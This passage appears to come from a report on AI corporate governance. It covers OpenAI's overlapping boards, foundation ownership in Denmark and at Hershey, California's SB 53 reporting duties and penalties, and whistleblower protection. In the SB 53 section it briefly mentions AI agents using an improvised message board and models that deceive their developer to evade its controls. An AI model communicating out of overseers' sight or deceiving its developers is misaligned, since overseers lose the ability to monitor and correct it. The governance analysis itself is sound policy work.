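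The two boards also overlap almost completely. Every Foundation director except Kolter sits on the company's board, so the people who can dismiss the company's directors are mostly company directors themselves. Under the agreements, OpenAI has until late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, to name a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. As of September it had not done so, but it had added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

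Shareholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025, they would have needed Microsoft's votes to do this against the Foundation's wishes, because shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation held only about 47 per cent.

Attorneys general can help least when a guardian sincerely pursues a wrong end. The Foundation will receive additional shares if the company's value per share rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed. Even a director who isn't greedy and wants the Foundation to pay for curing diseases could come to see a fast-growing company as the best thing for humanity, and would sincerely tell the attorneys general so.

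Public officials also have ends of their own. In 2002 the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company, and uses the income to run a school for children in need, considered selling its stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, arguing that it would hurt the local community. The trustees then abandoned the plan. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that the intervention had cost roughly $850 million in value, without benefiting the children.

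OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. It had not published the first by September, when Not For Private Gain asked it to explain how the committee had used its authority and what it had known before the July incident. Those are the right questions because the answers would show whether the committee lacks information or fails to act on it.

### Companies that foundations own

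OpenAI's arrangement is unusual in America but resembles older ones in Europe. In Denmark, a founder can give a controlling stake in a company to a foundation, which has no owners and must follow its charter. The charter typically directs it to look after the company and give surplus income to good causes. Foundations control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk in this way. Since 1969, US tax law has generally stopped private foundations from holding more than a fifth of a business.

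In a 2018 study, the economist Steen Thomsen and three colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others. The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often, as one would expect of companies whose owner cannot be tempted to sell to a takeover bidder.

Comparisons of survival are easy to get wrong, however. Suppose every company has a 5 per cent chance of closing each year, whoever owns it. About 13 per cent will reach 40. Now suppose some founders give their companies to foundations when the companies are 20 years old. Those companies have survived their first 20 years, so about 36 per cent of them will reach 40. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that foundations nearly triple a company's chances, although in this example they have no effect. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing companies of the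 same age. It is harder to allow for founders who give away only companies they expect to last.

A company can also outlive its purpose. Fried and Reiter argue that the foundations behind Novo Nordisk and Hershey have missions closely aligned with investors' interests, so they seldom have to choose between the two. In October 2025, for example, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, its foundation pressed for faster change than the board wanted. The chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's own chairman took over. The foundation used its power decisively, but to make the company more competitive. No Danish foundation has had to decide whether to hold back its company's best product for the sake of outsiders.

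Foundation ownership works best against wrong ends that come from investors. It does little about the failure Michels described, in which people treat the organisation's survival as the goal. A charter that requires the foundation to look after the company may even encourage this.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports two findings from the work of Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann: some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps preserve the foundation's influence, and foundations do better when their directors think of themselves as owners. OpenAI lacks much of this separation because its two boards are nearly identical. Anthropic's trustees are separate from management but, according to the chapter, are unlikely to come to feel like owners because they serve one-year terms.

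### Disclosure and penalties under California's SB 53

A law can reach every large developer, whereas guardians and foundations exist only where founders or officials have set them up. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must follow its published safety framework, send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

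The reporting duties help with ignorance because the company has to do an assessment before it can summarise it. A board that has never asked what its models do inside the company will at least have a document on the subject. But the definition of a critical incident leaves gaps. Most of its categories require somebody to have been hurt. Another covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Staff who see agents using an improvised message board would have to recognise it as that kind of deception before reporting it.

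Better information alone does not stop people who already know what is wrong. Volkswagen's supervisors had excellent data on their cars' emissions and used it to make the cheating more reliable. Penalties are supposed to deter such people, but SB 53's are small for a company the size of Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A developer that would lose a week's sales by finishing a safety test might regard the maximum fine as a low price for skipping it, much as Tenbrunsel and Messick's players did when they faced a token penalty. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt the developer more than the fine.

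Developers can also limit their legal risk by promising less in the framework that the law covers. Not For Private Gain's comparison of OpenAI's two frameworks suggests that OpenAI has done this. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules, omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability. It says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, whereas the Preparedness Framework has them test models. It also largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI could follow the weaker document fully and truthfully report this to the state. A minimum standard set by law, rather than by the company, would close this gap.

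### Protection for whistleblowers

Regulators and directors usually learn about knowing deviation from an insider. A Volkswagen employee told Californian officials about the company's software after more than a year of official questions had failed to uncover it. A 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, found that employees had exposed 17 per cent of them, more than the official market regulator had. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

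SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who work on the risk of critical incidents and report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to directors at least quarterly. The channel directly addresses the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, because a warning can reach the board without passing through each layer of management. It might have helped the OpenAI employees who warned executives about security. It would have helped less with the message board in May if the team that noticed it thought it was merely odd.

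The law protects whistleblowers but does not pay them. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where American law often lets a whistleblower keep a share of the money the government recovers, and only 14 per cent in other industries. Such rewards would suit AI less well, because a skipped safety test seldom leaves money to recover. But protection from dismissal does not compensate an engineer with millions of dollars in shares if speaking up lowers the share price.

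SB 53's protection also depends on whom an employee tells. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for telling METR too much, as Korbak suspects, the law probably would not protect those conversations, even though OpenAI had invited METR to investigate.
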